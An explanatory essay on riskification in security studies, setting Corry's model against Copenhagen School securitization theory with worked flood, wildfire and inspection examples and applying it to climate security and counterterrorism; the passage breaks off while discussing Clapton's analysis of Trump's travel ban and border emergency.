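# Riskification: how risk logic enters security and climate governance

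## Threats, risks and the process called riskification

Riskification is the process by which people come to describe and govern a problem as a risk rather than as an enemy to defeat or an emergency to end. A risk in this sense is a set of conditions that could lead to harm and that someone ought to manage. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, gave the term its main academic meaning in 2012, in an argument about whether climate change had become a security issue. The same question has since come up about energy supply, cyber attacks and advanced artificial intelligence.

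Whether a government treats a problem as a threat or a risk affects how it responds. A government that regards rising seas as an attack on the nation may invoke emergency powers, while one that regards them as a risk will more likely commission assessments, rewrite building codes and raise sea walls over several decades.

*Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) notes that Chaia Heller used the word before Corry. In 2002, in work on the dispute over genetically modified crops, Heller applied it to people who treat risk as the most suitable frame for debate. Organization scholars such as Hardy and Maguire, in *Organizing Risk*, use it for the spread of risk management inside firms and other organizations, where people increasingly organize in the name of risk.

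Corry built his version as a counterpart to an older theory, securitization, and took over much of its vocabulary.

### Securitization

During the 1980s and 1990s, scholars argued about how broadly to define "security". Traditionally, it meant a state's capacity to defend itself militarily. Reformers wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, thought they had failed to ask what makes something a security problem. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he argued that calling something a security problem makes it one.

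Wæver drew on the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had observed that some utterances do things as well as describe them, as when a person says "I do" at a wedding or names a ship. Austin called these speech acts. Wæver argued that saying "security" is also a speech act, by which a state's representative claims a special right "to use whatever means are necessary" to block some development.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central book of the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes its parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, meaning whatever has a legitimate claim to survive. This is most often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry,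 a local species or the planet's climate. The declaration is a "securitizing move". It becomes a securitization only when the relevant audience, which may be the public or a narrower elite, accepts that the danger is existential and warrants exceptional measures, meaning actions outside the rules that normally bind those in power.

Buzan and Wæver later defined securitization in a sentence that Stritzel (2007) quotes. A political community comes to share an understanding of something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object", and this enables a call for urgent and exceptional measures. Because the understanding must be shared, a leader cannot securitize an issue alone.

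Most problems are never securitized. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed issues on a range from non-political, where no public authority takes an interest, through political, where governments make decisions and spend money under the usual procedures, to securitized. An issue can move in either direction, and its place need not depend much on how many people it kills. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet societies accept road deaths as a fact of life, whereas governments have used terrorism since September 2001 to justify suspending civil rights and fighting wars.

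Sending soldiers abroad can still be normal politics. In an interview for Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan gave the example of Danish peacekeepers in Bosnia. He argued that sending them was normal politics, part of Danish foreign policy, because nothing essential to Denmark was in danger of disappearing. Buzan added that Wæver's phrase for security politics was "panic politics".

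The theory's founders were wary of treating issues as security problems. Wæver's 1995 essay was partly a warning to environmentalists who hoped that the word "security" would win their cause more attention. He argued that the word evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which is not always an improvement. He also thought that power holders would abuse it. When a ruling elite is pressed to accept unwanted change, it can at any time declare the challenge a security problem and claim special powers against it.

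In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan (2020) list the harms they expect from any securitization: its logic of necessity silences dissent, narrows choice and gives a smaller elite more power. They therefore prefer, in the abstract, desecuritization, which moves an issue back out of emergency mode. In a concrete case, the urgency may outweigh these harms, and the people involved have to judge that for themselves. Some critics think that the climate crisis is such a case, and that governments will not mobilize enough resources without securitization.

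Wæver and Buzan are much less definite about where an issue goes when it leaves emergency mode. They deliberately define "normal politics" only as whatever prevailed before the exception, because they want the theory to work in dictatorships as well as democracies. In their early texts they had treated desecuritization as a return to political debate. Claudia Aradau objected in 2004 that an issue can equally pass to experts who manage it as a risk, which also takes it out of public debate, and Wæver and Buzan conceded the point. An issue can therefore move from emergency mode to at least two places. One is normal politics in a narrower sense than theirs, meaning open bargaining and trade-offs between goods, with no claim of threat or special precaution. The other is expert risk management, which the 1998 theory barely covered.

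Other critics identified the same gap by looking at everyday practice. In *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, Gad and Petersen (2011) read 83 journal articles from 1996 to 2009 and found one group of scholars who complained that the theory misses security policy that bureaucracies build up by routine. Risk management is mostly routine, and a ministry can run it for decades without anyone giving a dramatic speech.

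### What people mean by risk

Risk analysts do not agree on what a risk is, and they have largely stopped trying to. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018), a professional body, concluded that a single set of definitions was unrealistic. Its glossary offers seven general definitions of risk and, separately, a list of ways to measure it. Terje Aven, the Norwegian risk scholar who led the glossary committee, had earlier compared eleven definitions (Aven 2010). The debate over riskification relies mainly on three ways of thinking about risk, and the example of an invented city helps to distinguish them.

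The city stands on a river that has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding it in any given year. A flood would do €500 million of damage.

**Probability combined with severity** is the engineer's and the insurer's usual meaning. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss:

0.01 × €500 million = €5 million a year

The €5 million figure is useful because the council can compare it with the cost of a barrier or with the expected loss from fires. But very different futures produce the same figure. A leaking water main that costs the city exactly €5 million every year has the same expected loss as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a €50 billion catastrophe that would ruin the city. Aven gives the examples of nuclear accidents and terrorism, where the expected number of deaths might be 0.01 although millions could die. An analyst can partly fix this by listing each scenario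 with its own probability and consequence instead of multiplying the two.

However, no such list shows who gets hurt. The city's €5 million is the same whether the water ruins insured warehouses or the basements of tenants who could afford nothing better. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, note that psychologists, social scientists and moral philosophers often include further questions in the idea of risk: who is exposed to it, whether they chose it, and whether people or nature caused it.

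Many social scientists prefer to define risk as **uncertainty about something people value**. Morsut and Engen give a definition they describe as well accepted, in which a risk is an uncertain consequence of an event or activity for something that people value. They credit it to Aven, but Aven attributes nearly the same wording to a 2005 white paper by Ortwin Renn and criticizes it. Aven objects that if a risk is the consequence itself, nobody can call it high or low, or compare two options by how risky they are. Aven and Renn had examined this problem together in 2009, in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, though they granted that such definitions give risk research a sound foundation. They proposed a definition that combines uncertainty about what an activity will lead to with how severe the results would be for whatever people value.

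The change makes probability only one of several tools for expressing what people do not know. Aven illustrates the reason with offshore divers. Suppose that an analyst in the 1970s estimated a 1% chance that a diver would develop health problems from the work over the next thirty years. Nothing known at the time pointed to a higher figure, but many divers later fell seriously ill. The low figure looked reassuring, but it did not reflect how little anyone then understood about the effects of deep diving.

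Likewise, the figure of 1 in 100 for the river rests on old flood records and the assumption that the river will keep behaving as it did. If heavier rain has already raised the true figure to 1 in 40, the expected loss is €12.5 million. Aven would have the analyst report the number together with the knowledge behind it and the strength of that knowledge. This is more honest but harder to use, because Aven accepts that the extra uncertainties will normally have to be described in words, and a council cannot put a description into a budget calculation.

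The economist Frank Knight proposed a narrower definition in 1921, keeping "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and calling the rest "uncertainty". A city with no flood records faces a risk in Aven's usage, possibly a worse one, but not in Knight's.

**Hazard, exposure and vulnerability** are the three terms into which specialists in climate adaptation usually break risk down. The Society for Risk Analysis includes a version of the formula among its measures of expected loss. It multiplies the probability that the hazard occurs, the probability that the thing at stake is exposed when the hazard occurs, and the expected damage when both happen. Damage under those conditions measures vulnerability. In the river city the hazard is high water. Without a barrier, high water always reaches the streets, so the exposure term is 1:

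0.01 × 1 × €500 million = €5 million a year

The answer has not changed, but the council can now see more than one way to reduce the risk. If residents waterproofed their ground floors and a flood then did only €300 million of damage, the expected loss would fall to €3 million even if the river stayed the same. The formula therefore suits people who want to govern the conditions behind a disaster, where the hazard itself may be beyond anyone's control.

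The formula still produces an average, with an average's weaknesses. It also takes its three terms as given, so it leaves out why poor households ended up on the lowest ground and who granted the building permits. The terms can also affect each other. Once a barrier is in place, developers may build behind it, so a flood that gets over it destroys more than before.

### One flood, seen as a risk

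The council now considers a barrier that would cut the yearly probability of flooding from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The river would rise as often as before, but the water would get through only one time in ten. Expected loss would fall from €5 million to €0.5 million a year, a saving of €4.5 million.

Everything in that calculation belongs to the **risk concept**, which defines what a risk is and how to put a value on it. Using the concept doesn't commit anyone to anything, so an insurer in another country could work out the €5 million and set a premium without any further involvement with the city.

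A council that adopts **risk logic** regards flooding as an ongoing condition of life beside a river, with no enemy to defeat and no date on which the danger ends. Morsut and Engen describe such risks as possible harms from many sources, at an uncertain point in the future. The council therefore addresses the conditions that would let high water do damage: housing on low ground, paved hillsides that shed rain quickly, a hospital that depends on one electrical substation. Corry, who treats riskification as a process separate from securitization, calls these the "conditions of possibility for harm". The council responds with a long programme of building rules, drills, spare generators and perhaps the barrier.

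Riskification is the process by which people in the city came to think this way. Residents may once have blamed floods on bad luck or on farmers upstream. Then an engineer published a flood map, banks began to ask for it before lending, and the council had to appoint someone to keep it up to date. Together they could change the city's politics without any of them intending to.

**Risk governance** consists of the institutions and procedures through which people assess a risk, judge whether it is acceptable, manage it and discuss it in public. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary defines it as all the actors, rules and processes that affect how people gather and share risk information and make decisions.

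Whether a flood barrier is worth building depends partly on how the council discounts future savings. Suppose the barrier costs €200 million, lasts indefinitely and saves €4.5 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth €150 million today, which is less than the barrier costs. At 1.5%, they are worth €300 million, which is more than it costs. The choice of rate is a judgment about how much the residents of the next century count, and flood records contain no evidence on that.

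The council must then decide who pays for the barrier. It could charge the riverside owners, who gain most, or all taxpayers, including those on the hill whose homes will never flood. It must also decide how much danger to tolerate. Without the barrier, a household with a thirty-year mortgage has about a 26% chance of at least one flood before it finishes paying. With the barrier, the chance is about 3%. The finance department and a family with a disabled grandparent on the ground floor may disagree about whether 3% is low enough.

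The concept of risk, its logic and its governance do not always occur together. A city may have excellent flood estimates while its officials still think of floods as acts of God. Officials in another city may think about floods entirely in terms of risk but have no body with the power to stop building on the flood plain. A table of probabilities in a policy document is therefore weak evidence of riskification. Even where riskification has occurred, it is weak evidence that the city has become safer.

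### The same flood as a threat, and as ordinary business

The politics of a flood can change while the river, the probability of flooding and the expected damage stay the same. Suppose that after a night of record rain, the mayor announces that the city will not survive another flood and blames an upstream dam across the national border, whose operators release water without warning. The danger now has an identifiable source and may strike within weeks. The mayor asks for power to suspend planning appeals, clear the riverside streets and put the army on the embankments.

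This is **threat logic**, which treats a problem as a direct and urgent danger to defend against or eliminate. In the terms of the 1998 theory, the mayor is the securitizing actor and the city is the referent object. The speech remains a securitizing move unless the council and the residents accept it. If they do, they have securitized the flood, and the barrier may go up in a single year. The drawbacks that Wæver and Buzan list would probably follow. Tenants in the cleared streets would struggle to be heard, a few officials would make most of the decisions, and the paved hillsides might drop out of the discussion because they don't resemble an enemy.

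Under **normal politics**, the barrier competes with a tram extension and a new school for money in the capital budget. The hill district wants the tram. Riverside councillors trade their votes on the school for support on the barrier, but still lose. Nobody has claimed that the city's survival is at stake or that floods deserve special precaution. The council funds the tram, and the city still bears an expected loss of €5 million a year, which may be a sensible choice.

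Normal politics and risk logic are closer to each other than either is to emergency politics. Under both, people bargain over who pays for a flood barrier. They differ mostly in whether flooding remains a priority. A city that follows risk logic has an office whose job is to reduce the probability of a flood, and perhaps a target of 1 in 1,000 that outlasts an election. In normal politics, politicians decide again at every budget whether to fund flood protection.

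Vocabulary doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. The mayor can quote the figure of 1 in 100 during an emergency speech, and risk analysts use security words in a calmer sense. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis defines a threat as a source of risk, which can include an earthquake, and being secure as facing no unacceptable risk from deliberate acts. An engineer's report can mention flood threats throughout and propose only a better pump.

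## Corry's case that risk politics is separate from security politics

After the attacks of September 2001, many security scholars turned to studying risk. They looked at how governments traced terrorists' money, policed borders and sorted travellers by how dangerous they might be. Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, discusses this work alongside that of the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who had argued in 1992 that industrial progress creates new dangers. Beck feared that societies intent on preventing the worst might end up in a permanent state of emergency.

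When Corry (2012) wrote *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, writers from several schools of thought were suggesting that risk was in effect the new security. They thought governments were taking exceptional measures against dangers that were only hypothetical, or that threatened nobody's survival, and then making those measures permanent. Corry agreed that such a change would be momentous, and noted that the Copenhagen School had hardly addressed it in its theory of securitization.

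Securitization theory could not simply absorb the idea of risk, because it requires both an existential danger and exceptional measures. Accepting merely possible harms would remove the first requirement, and accepting permanent measures would remove the second, since permanent measures become the normal rules. Without these requirements, "securitization" would cover seat belt laws as well as martial law. But scholars who studied only what met the strict definition would have little to say about much of what security ministries now do.

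Corry's solution was to treat risk politics as a different kind of politics, with its own speech act and consequences. Scholars could then keep the strict meaning of securitization and use a separate word, riskification, for the cases that fit it poorly.

### How the model works

Lingevičius divides Corry's model into three elements. A town in a pine forest, at the end of a dry summer, can illustrate them.

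Like securitization, the model begins with a **referent object**, in this case the town. In a securitization, something outside the town endangers it, while in a riskification the town's safety depends largely on its own features, such as wooden roofs and a single road out.

The speaker then describes **conditions of possibility for harm**, whereas a securitizing speaker would name a direct threat. The fire chief might tell the council that the undergrowth is dry, that the newest streets run straight into the trees and that the water pressure is low. The chief doesn't have to name a suspect or a date, but still has to persuade people. Odeyemi (2021) writes in *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, a doctoral thesis that develops Corry's ideas, that Corry expects a would-be riskifier to point convincingly to harmful events that could happen.

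The response is a **governance programme**, which Corry, quoted by Morsut and Engen, describes as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". The town clears a strip of forest, bans wooden roofs and inspects gardens every spring. The programme has to change the behaviour of the people it protects. Corry calls a referent object in this position a "governance-object".

Corry calls risk politics "second-order" security politics. It deals with the conditions that would allow harm to happen, while first-order security deals with whoever or whatever is about to cause it.

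Corry's model is less clear about harms large enough to destroy the referent object. He writes that riskification is not characterized by an existential threat that leads to exceptional measures against "external and ungovernable threatening others". This rules out a combination of features, so it need not limit risk politics to smaller dangers. A fire that could destroy the whole town, for example, might still lead only to measures such as garden inspections. On this reading, the size of the harm does not determine whether an issue belongs to risk or security politics, which bears on Corry's later writing about existential risk.

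### Three kinds of politics compared

Corry also compared riskification with securitization and normal politics on three points: the kind of story a speaker has to tell (the grammar), the course of action the story calls for (the political imperative), and what becomes legitimate once an audience accepts the story (the performative effects).

| | Securitization | Riskification | Normal politics |
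|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | A direct threat endangers the survival of something valued | Certain conditions make it possible for harm to come to something that people can govern | People want different goods and cannot have all of them |
| **Political imperative** | Defend the referent object against the threat | Make the referent object more resilient and easier to govern, through precaution | Bargain over how much of each good to provide |
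| **Performative effects** | Exceptional measures become legitimate | Precautionary measures become legitimate despite high uncertainty, often for the long term | Trade-offs under the usual rules remain legitimate |

The column for normal politics helps explain where an issue goes when an emergency ends, which Wæver and Buzan had left unclear. Corry argues that the logic of ordinary politics is easier to see once risk politics has its own category. The forest town might lift its state of emergency and go back to weighing spending on fire engines against spending on school buses. It might equally set up a permanent fire-risk office, which would benefit different people.

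Actual policies can be hard to place in the table. Morsut and Engen use the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate riskification, because the authorities explained these serious interventions openly and the public therefore saw them as legitimate. However, public acceptance is also part of the definition of securitization, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two. A lockdown responds to an identified virus, starts within days and suspends freedoms that governments normally have to respect, and most of these features belong in the securitization column. Stockpiling masks and keeping spare hospital beds for a pandemic that may never come would be a much clearer case of riskification.

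### The arsonist and the dry forest

Corry bases the model on a distinction between two kinds of cause. He holds that threat-based security deals with direct causes of harm, whereas risk-based security deals with constitutive causes, which he also calls conditions of possibility.

Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a dry forest and forty houses burn down. The arsonist is the direct cause. The dry forest and the houses built in it are constitutive causes, because they don't start the fire but make the disaster possible. If the town focuses on the arsonist, it will pay for patrols and detectives. An arrest would end that danger but do nothing about fires started by lightning, campfires or a fallen power line. The town could instead focus on the conditions by thinning the trees and replacing the roofs. This would give some protection whatever starts the next fire, though the arsonist may still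 be at large.

But the dry forest is also a cause of the fire in the ordinary sense of the word. Without the drought, the forty houses might still be standing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made the general point in 1965 with the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was enough to burn the house down only in combination with other factors, such as flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler. People tend to single out an arsonist from such a set of causes because arson is unusual and someone deserves the blame. That choice reflects what people care about rather than the physics of the fire, which would be the same if lightning had started it.

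The conditions in the example also differ from each other. The drought came before the fire and helped it spread, so it worked like any other cause. The position of the houses is part of what makes the fire harmful to anyone, since an equally large fire in an empty forest would not be a disaster for a town. The word "constitutive" fits the houses well and the drought rather badly, but Corry's category has to include both.

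The distinction therefore can't sort things in the world into direct causes and conditions. It can still separate two ways of presenting a problem, which is all a theory about speech acts needs. The mayor can truthfully blame the loss of forty houses in one night on an arsonist or on careless building, and each explanation leads to a different budget.

Under this defence, an analyst can no longer tell from the subject alone whether an issue is a threat or a risk. The analyst has to look at what the speaker wants people to do, and a single case can combine features that Corry's table keeps separate. For example, a governor might describe the houses in the forest as an intolerable fire hazard, declare a state of emergency and send in bulldozers without hearing the owners' appeals. This would combine the grammar of riskification with the effects of securitization. Corry has found two real patterns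 with a few exceptions if such cases are rare, but if they are common, his table only lists features that sometimes occur together.

### Rereading the literature on climate change

Corry demonstrated the model by critically reading studies that described climate change as securitized. The strongest evidence for this view comes from high politics, especially the United Nations Security Council. Maertens lists eight works, several published after Corry's article, that treat the Council as an example of climate securitization. Such studies analyse speeches and documents in which diplomats try to present climate change as a security issue, including a July 2011 statement by the Council's president.

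Under the strict definition, grave speeches are only securitizing moves. Securitization also requires exceptional measures, and governments have mostly responded to climate change with emissions targets, adaptation plans and more research. By the 1998 theory, then, the diplomats tried to securitize climate change and largely failed. But "failure" is an odd description when so much new policy followed. Corry's model describes the outcome better, because it allows that what looks like a failed securitization may be a successful riskification.

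Methmann and Rothe reached a similar finding in the same year, in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012). They examined how people around the world talk about cutting emissions, adapting to climate change, and the effects of climate change on security. They found much apocalyptic imagery but few exceptional measures, and concluded that the imagery mostly advanced a system of risk management. Angela Oels, whose work Odeyemi discusses, similarly argues that climate policy practices have moved into the security field and turned the climate threat into a governable risk.

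Methmann and Rothe also complicate Corry's account. They argue that everyday risk management depends for its legitimacy on a series of macrosecuritizations, meaning securitizations on a scale above the state. They compare this with the Christian clergy, whose daily guidance of believers could not do without images of the apocalypse. If they are right, threat and risk may still be different logics, but risk draws its authority from threat, as when a council buys flood maps because voters fear the end of civilization.

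Showing that people have not securitized climate change does not show that they have riskified it. They may be treating it as normal politics, as ministers do when they bargain over goods by giving up part of an emissions target in exchange for cheaper fuel. Securitization has a recognizable end point, when an audience accepts exceptional measures, but Corry's model offers analysts little help in telling when riskification has succeeded. Corry also does not identify who the riskifying actors are, as Morsut and Engen point out, and as Odeyemi does too.

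Lingevičius finds that the model's elements are described in too little detail to apply without further work, and that the model doesn't make clear whether risks come from inside or outside the community concerned. This vagueness lets later researchers adapt the model, but it also makes it harder to disprove a claim that an issue has been riskified than a claim that it has been securitized.

### The advantages and dangers of risk politics

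Corry argues that risk politics has advantages and dangers of its own. Its main advantage is that it promotes long-term precautionary governance, which means acting on serious possible harms before there is proof. Risk politics needs neither an enemy nor emergency powers. This difference from security politics could matter a great deal to people who leave home because of climate change. Odeyemi associates securitization with stronger border defences to keep climate migrants out. A government following risk logic would look instead at why people live where the sea can reach them and what would allow them to stay or move safely.

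The dangers come largely from the same features. Riskification tends to produce what Corry, quoted by Morsut and Engen, calls "programmes for permanent changes". An emergency can end when the police catch the arsonist, but the risk of a forest fire never goes away, so fire inspections have no obvious end. Corry describes the policy behind such programmes as long-term societal engineering, which Odeyemi explains as deliberately guiding the public towards a particular way of thinking and acting. In the forest town, this might begin with advice about which shrubs to plant and eventually lead residents to blame a neighbour's garden for a fire that a badly maintained power line started.

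The writers who called risk the new security feared permanent measures against hypothetical dangers, and a riskified town still has them. Corry's argument changes the diagnosis because the inspectors work under ordinary law, so complaints about a suspended constitution would miss the problem. Critics would do better to examine how the council chose the inspectors' powers and whether anyone can take them away.

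Wæver agreed that securitization and risk should stay distinct. In *Politics, Security, Theory* (2011), he also wants scholars to judge the politics of a theory by how it shapes the work they do with it. The distinction matters by that standard, because scholars who defined securitization broadly enough to include garden inspections would no longer be able to tell when a government had broken its normal rules. However, Wæver had an interest in guarding his theory's boundaries, so his agreement is better evidence that Corry's proposal is consistent with the theory than that it describes actual politics accurately.

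### Odeyemi's "climate-riskification"

Odeyemi tried to turn Corry's general model into a tool for studying climate diplomacy, called climate-riskification. The thesis examines transcripts of meetings held between 2001 and 2019 in the Security Council, the European Union and the United Nations climate convention, along with interviews with ten experts. It also identifies the riskifiers, which Corry did not do, as an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who advise politicians on difficult questions and, in this case, promote the idea of climate security.

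*Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (2021), an article based on the thesis, responds to two common criticisms of Corry. One is that the logics of risk and threat intersect, so descriptions of climate change should not emphasise risk at the expense of threat. The other is that riskifying climate change may be counterproductive.

Odeyemi largely accepts that the logics intersect. The thesis allows them to operate side by side and treats climate security as something people can discuss through either or both. This reply is reasonable, if limited. A diplomat can warn of islands being submerged in one sentence and ask for better drought forecasts in the next, but this doesn't show that the warning and the request are the same thing. Analysts also need the distinction between the two logics to notice when a speaker mixes them.

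But Odeyemi goes further and writes that securitization requires riskification. That would make risk politics a step towards security politics, which is close to the view that Corry set out to replace. The claim also seems false, because a country under surprise attack can securitize its attacker within hours, without any earlier talk of risk. Odeyemi's comparison of the two processes adds to the confusion because it places the precautionary principle under securitization, although Corry makes precaution central to riskification.

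The Security Council is the main test. After briefly examining its debates, the article concludes that climate-riskification has occurred there. The thesis treats riskification as evident when there is little or no serious dispute and the audience agrees that statements about climate change deserve further open discussion as a security matter. This is an easy standard, because agreeing to further discussion falls far short of a programme that reduces vulnerability.

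States have also continued to disagree seriously about whether climate change is a security matter. China told the Council in 2007 that climate change was essentially a matter of sustainable development and belonged with the climate convention. Russia objected in 2018 that a speech by the UN's deputy secretary-general implied a link between climate and security without sound scientific evidence. People could riskify a danger that did not exist, so Odeyemi's article is wrong to take the occurrence of riskification as a sign that climate-related security risks are real. The evidence that climate change harms people has to come from elsewhere.

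More recent developments give Odeyemi somewhat better support. Kyed and Chambers (2026), in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council*, report that a majority of Council members have backed work on climate and security since 2011 and that the topic now features in 11 missions. It has never gained a formal thematic mandate, and it is under renewed strain from geopolitical divisions, funding cuts and US withdrawal from climate commitments. Work that spreads gradually through existing missions looks more like risk politics than an emergency response. Its dependence on budgets and coalitions also makes it partly resemble normal politics.

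Odeyemi has less to offer on the criticism that riskification may be counterproductive. Odeyemi notes that people have exaggerated how many migrants climate change would send to rich countries, and warns that scenarios can overstate or understate what will happen. Odeyemi's remedy is for speakers to state clearly who or what is at risk and how uncertain the scenario is. This is good advice for dealing with the danger that inflated claims will discredit the people who make them or frighten the public into closing borders.

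Odeyemi's remedy does not deal with the possibility that officials will call climate change a security risk and then neglect the long term. For *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*, Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues studied British policy using government texts and focus groups with security experts and policymakers. They found that policy was skewed towards short-term decision cycles and did little about longer-term threats to the country's assets. They cite Corry for the argument that governments should concentrate on mitigating and governing climate change instead of treating it solely as a direct threat. A defender of Corry could reply that the British officials had adopted the vocabulary of risk but were still thinking on the timescale of threats. Even so, the clearer statements of uncertainty that Odeyemi recommends would not have lengthened their planning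 horizon.

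## The case that risk and emergency measures cannot be separated

Corry's table puts precaution and exceptional measures in separate columns, but the governor's decision to send bulldozers against a fire hazard fits both. Several scholars think such combinations are normal. Some argue that officials can use risk alone to justify breaking the rules. Others argue that talk of catastrophe ends up supporting routine management. A third group treats risk as a technique of government whose form keeps changing.

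Corry can reply to every case that threat logic and risk logic are ideal types. The sociologist Max Weber used this term for deliberately pure descriptions that no real case matches exactly, such as a bureaucracy in which every official follows the rules. Actual policies could then mix the two logics without undermining the distinction. But this reply works equally well against any counterexample, so it is useful only if Corry's defenders can say beforehand what would show that the distinction fails.

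### Beck's uncontrollable risks

Ulrich Beck thought that industrial societies once controlled their dangers through insurance. Insurers need enough past accidents to estimate how often they happen, and money has to be able to make good the losses. In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) argued that global risks such as climate change and terrorism meet neither condition. Their causes and effects are not confined to one place, and nobody can calculate their consequences or compensate the victims of an irreversible change.

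Beck defined risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. Once a terrorist attack happens, it is a catastrophe, and the risk is now that of another attack. On this view, a society can be safer than any before it and still feel compelled to act because it expects disaster. Beck also denied that risk is just probability multiplied by severity, since powerful people have more say than others over what counts as a risk and who has to bear it.

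Beck argued that ignorance leads governments from managing risk to taking emergency measures. When past experience is no guide, they have to consider every scenario, including the improbable ones. Politicians know that voters will punish them more for failing to prevent a disaster than for overreacting, so they promise a security they cannot deliver. Beck's main example was the Iraq War, which the United States and its allies fought partly to keep terrorists from obtaining chemical or nuclear weapons, without being able to know whether they would. A decision to do nothing would also have rested on ignorance. Beck saw a growing readiness, even in democracies, to torture prisoners and to threaten preventive nuclear strikes. In the lecture, Beck also listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might let individuals wage war.

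But Beck did not think that uncontrollable risks always lead to emergency rule. The lecture is hopeful in places, describing how two earthquakes helped to reconcile Greece and Turkey. It also gives the coolants known as CFCs as an example of ignorance. In 1974, some forty-five years after their invention, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The danger was global and nobody had foreseen it, but governments dealt with it through an ordinary treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rather than emergency measures. The treaty set deadlines for phasing out the chemicals and later added a fund to help poorer countries comply.

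This supports Corry's argument. If a global, unforeseen and possibly irreversible danger can lead to a long programme under normal law, those features do not explain the invasion of Iraq. A more likely explanation is that an army could overthrow Iraq's government but could not remove the danger to the ozone layer, which came from refrigerators and spray cans.

### Precaution in the war on terror

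Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, agreed with Beck that risk had become central to security but rejected much of the rest of his argument. They pointed out that insurers had not stopped covering terrorism. After September 2001, an official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers considered terrorism uninsurable for the time being, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government would share the losses. But the law described this help as temporary, and private companies went on selling cover, partly by passing the risk to investors willing to bet on it. Congress has since renewed the scheme several times, so Beck was closer to the truth than Aradau and van Munster suggested.

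Aradau and van Munster also object to Beck's treatment of catastrophic risks as things that exist before anyone tries to govern them. They wanted to know how officials turn a problem into a risk, and what those officials then do to people. Beck thought official control of such risks was largely a pretence, but Aradau and van Munster argue that the attempt at control matters whether or not it works, because each failure becomes a reason to demand more information and new technology. Beck still has defenders in the field, including Mythen and Walklate, whose *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis* (2016) urges security scholars to return to his work.

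Aradau and van Munster argued that the change occurs when insurance methods no longer work. They adopted the French philosopher François Ewald's view that precaution applies where science is uncertain and the possible damage is serious and irreversible. They found that counterterrorism officials no longer accept any level of risk, plan from the worst case, and shift the burden of proof to suspects, who have to show that they are harmless.

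The demand for zero risk has large practical effects. Suppose 1,000 ships visit an island each year, and some carry a beetle that would ruin its only crop. Fifty of the ships come from infested ports, and each has a 10% chance of carrying the beetle. Each of the other 950 has a 0.1% chance.

50 × 0.10 = 5 infested ships a year

950 × 0.001 = 0.95 infested ships a year

If inspections always find the beetle, inspecting only the fifty suspect ships stops 84% of the infested ones. An insurer might be content with that, but a minister who will accept no risk has to order another 950 inspections to catch, on average, slightly less than one more infested ship a year.

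Aradau and van Munster described the same expansion in the surveillance of people. After the London bombings of July 2005, an official report found that nothing had marked out the four bombers beforehand. If anyone might be a terrorist, profiling a few groups is not enough, and governments turn to measures that cover the whole population, such as biometric identity documents. Aradau and van Munster thought that profiling still continued alongside this wider surveillance and became more arbitrary.

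They therefore concluded that exception and routine coexist. A minister may detain someone indefinitely on slight evidence while border officers screen passengers as they do every day. They see both as part of one effort to govern an uncertain future, and argue that scholars who study only dramatic decisions or only bureaucratic habits will miss part of it.

The British detentions are a good test of this claim. From 2001 the government held foreign terrorism suspects without trial, many of them in Belmarsh Prison in London. Aradau and van Munster mention that the evidence against the prisoners there might be no more than a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. This is clearly precaution in their sense. But the legal power to detain came from a claim of existential threat rather than from precaution. To obtain that power, the government had to suspend part of its obligations under the European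 Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do only in war or in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and it claimed that such an emergency existed. Precaution affected whom officials detained and how much evidence they thought they needed.

Corry can fairly call this a mixture, because its parts can be separated. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the detentions by eight to one. Most accepted that there was an emergency, but found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory because they applied only to foreigners. Parliament replaced them in 2005 with control orders, which could confine anyone, British or foreign, to a home address for much of the day. Yet precautionary restrictions continued after the original emergency power ended and could be applied to more people, much as Aradau and van Munster would expect.

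Aradau and van Munster use "precaution" to mean acting against suspected people on little evidence and at almost any cost, whereas Corry uses it to mean a programme that makes a town or a country more resilient. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the usual reference for the precautionary principle, is milder than Aradau and van Munster's version. It says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental damage. A government that invades a country on doubtful intelligence has dropped the requirement that measures be cost-effective. Corry can reasonably say that such an invasion follows threat logic with a low standard of proof, but then precaution alone no longer identifies an issue as riskified.

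### The travel ban and the border wall

The international relations scholar William Clapton (2020) makes the same point using two decisions by Donald Trump. In January 2017, Trump suspended entry to the United States for people from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days. In February 2019, he declared a national emergency at the border with Mexico to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Clapton argues that in both cases officials used risk to justify exceptional measures, which Corry's table lists under threats.

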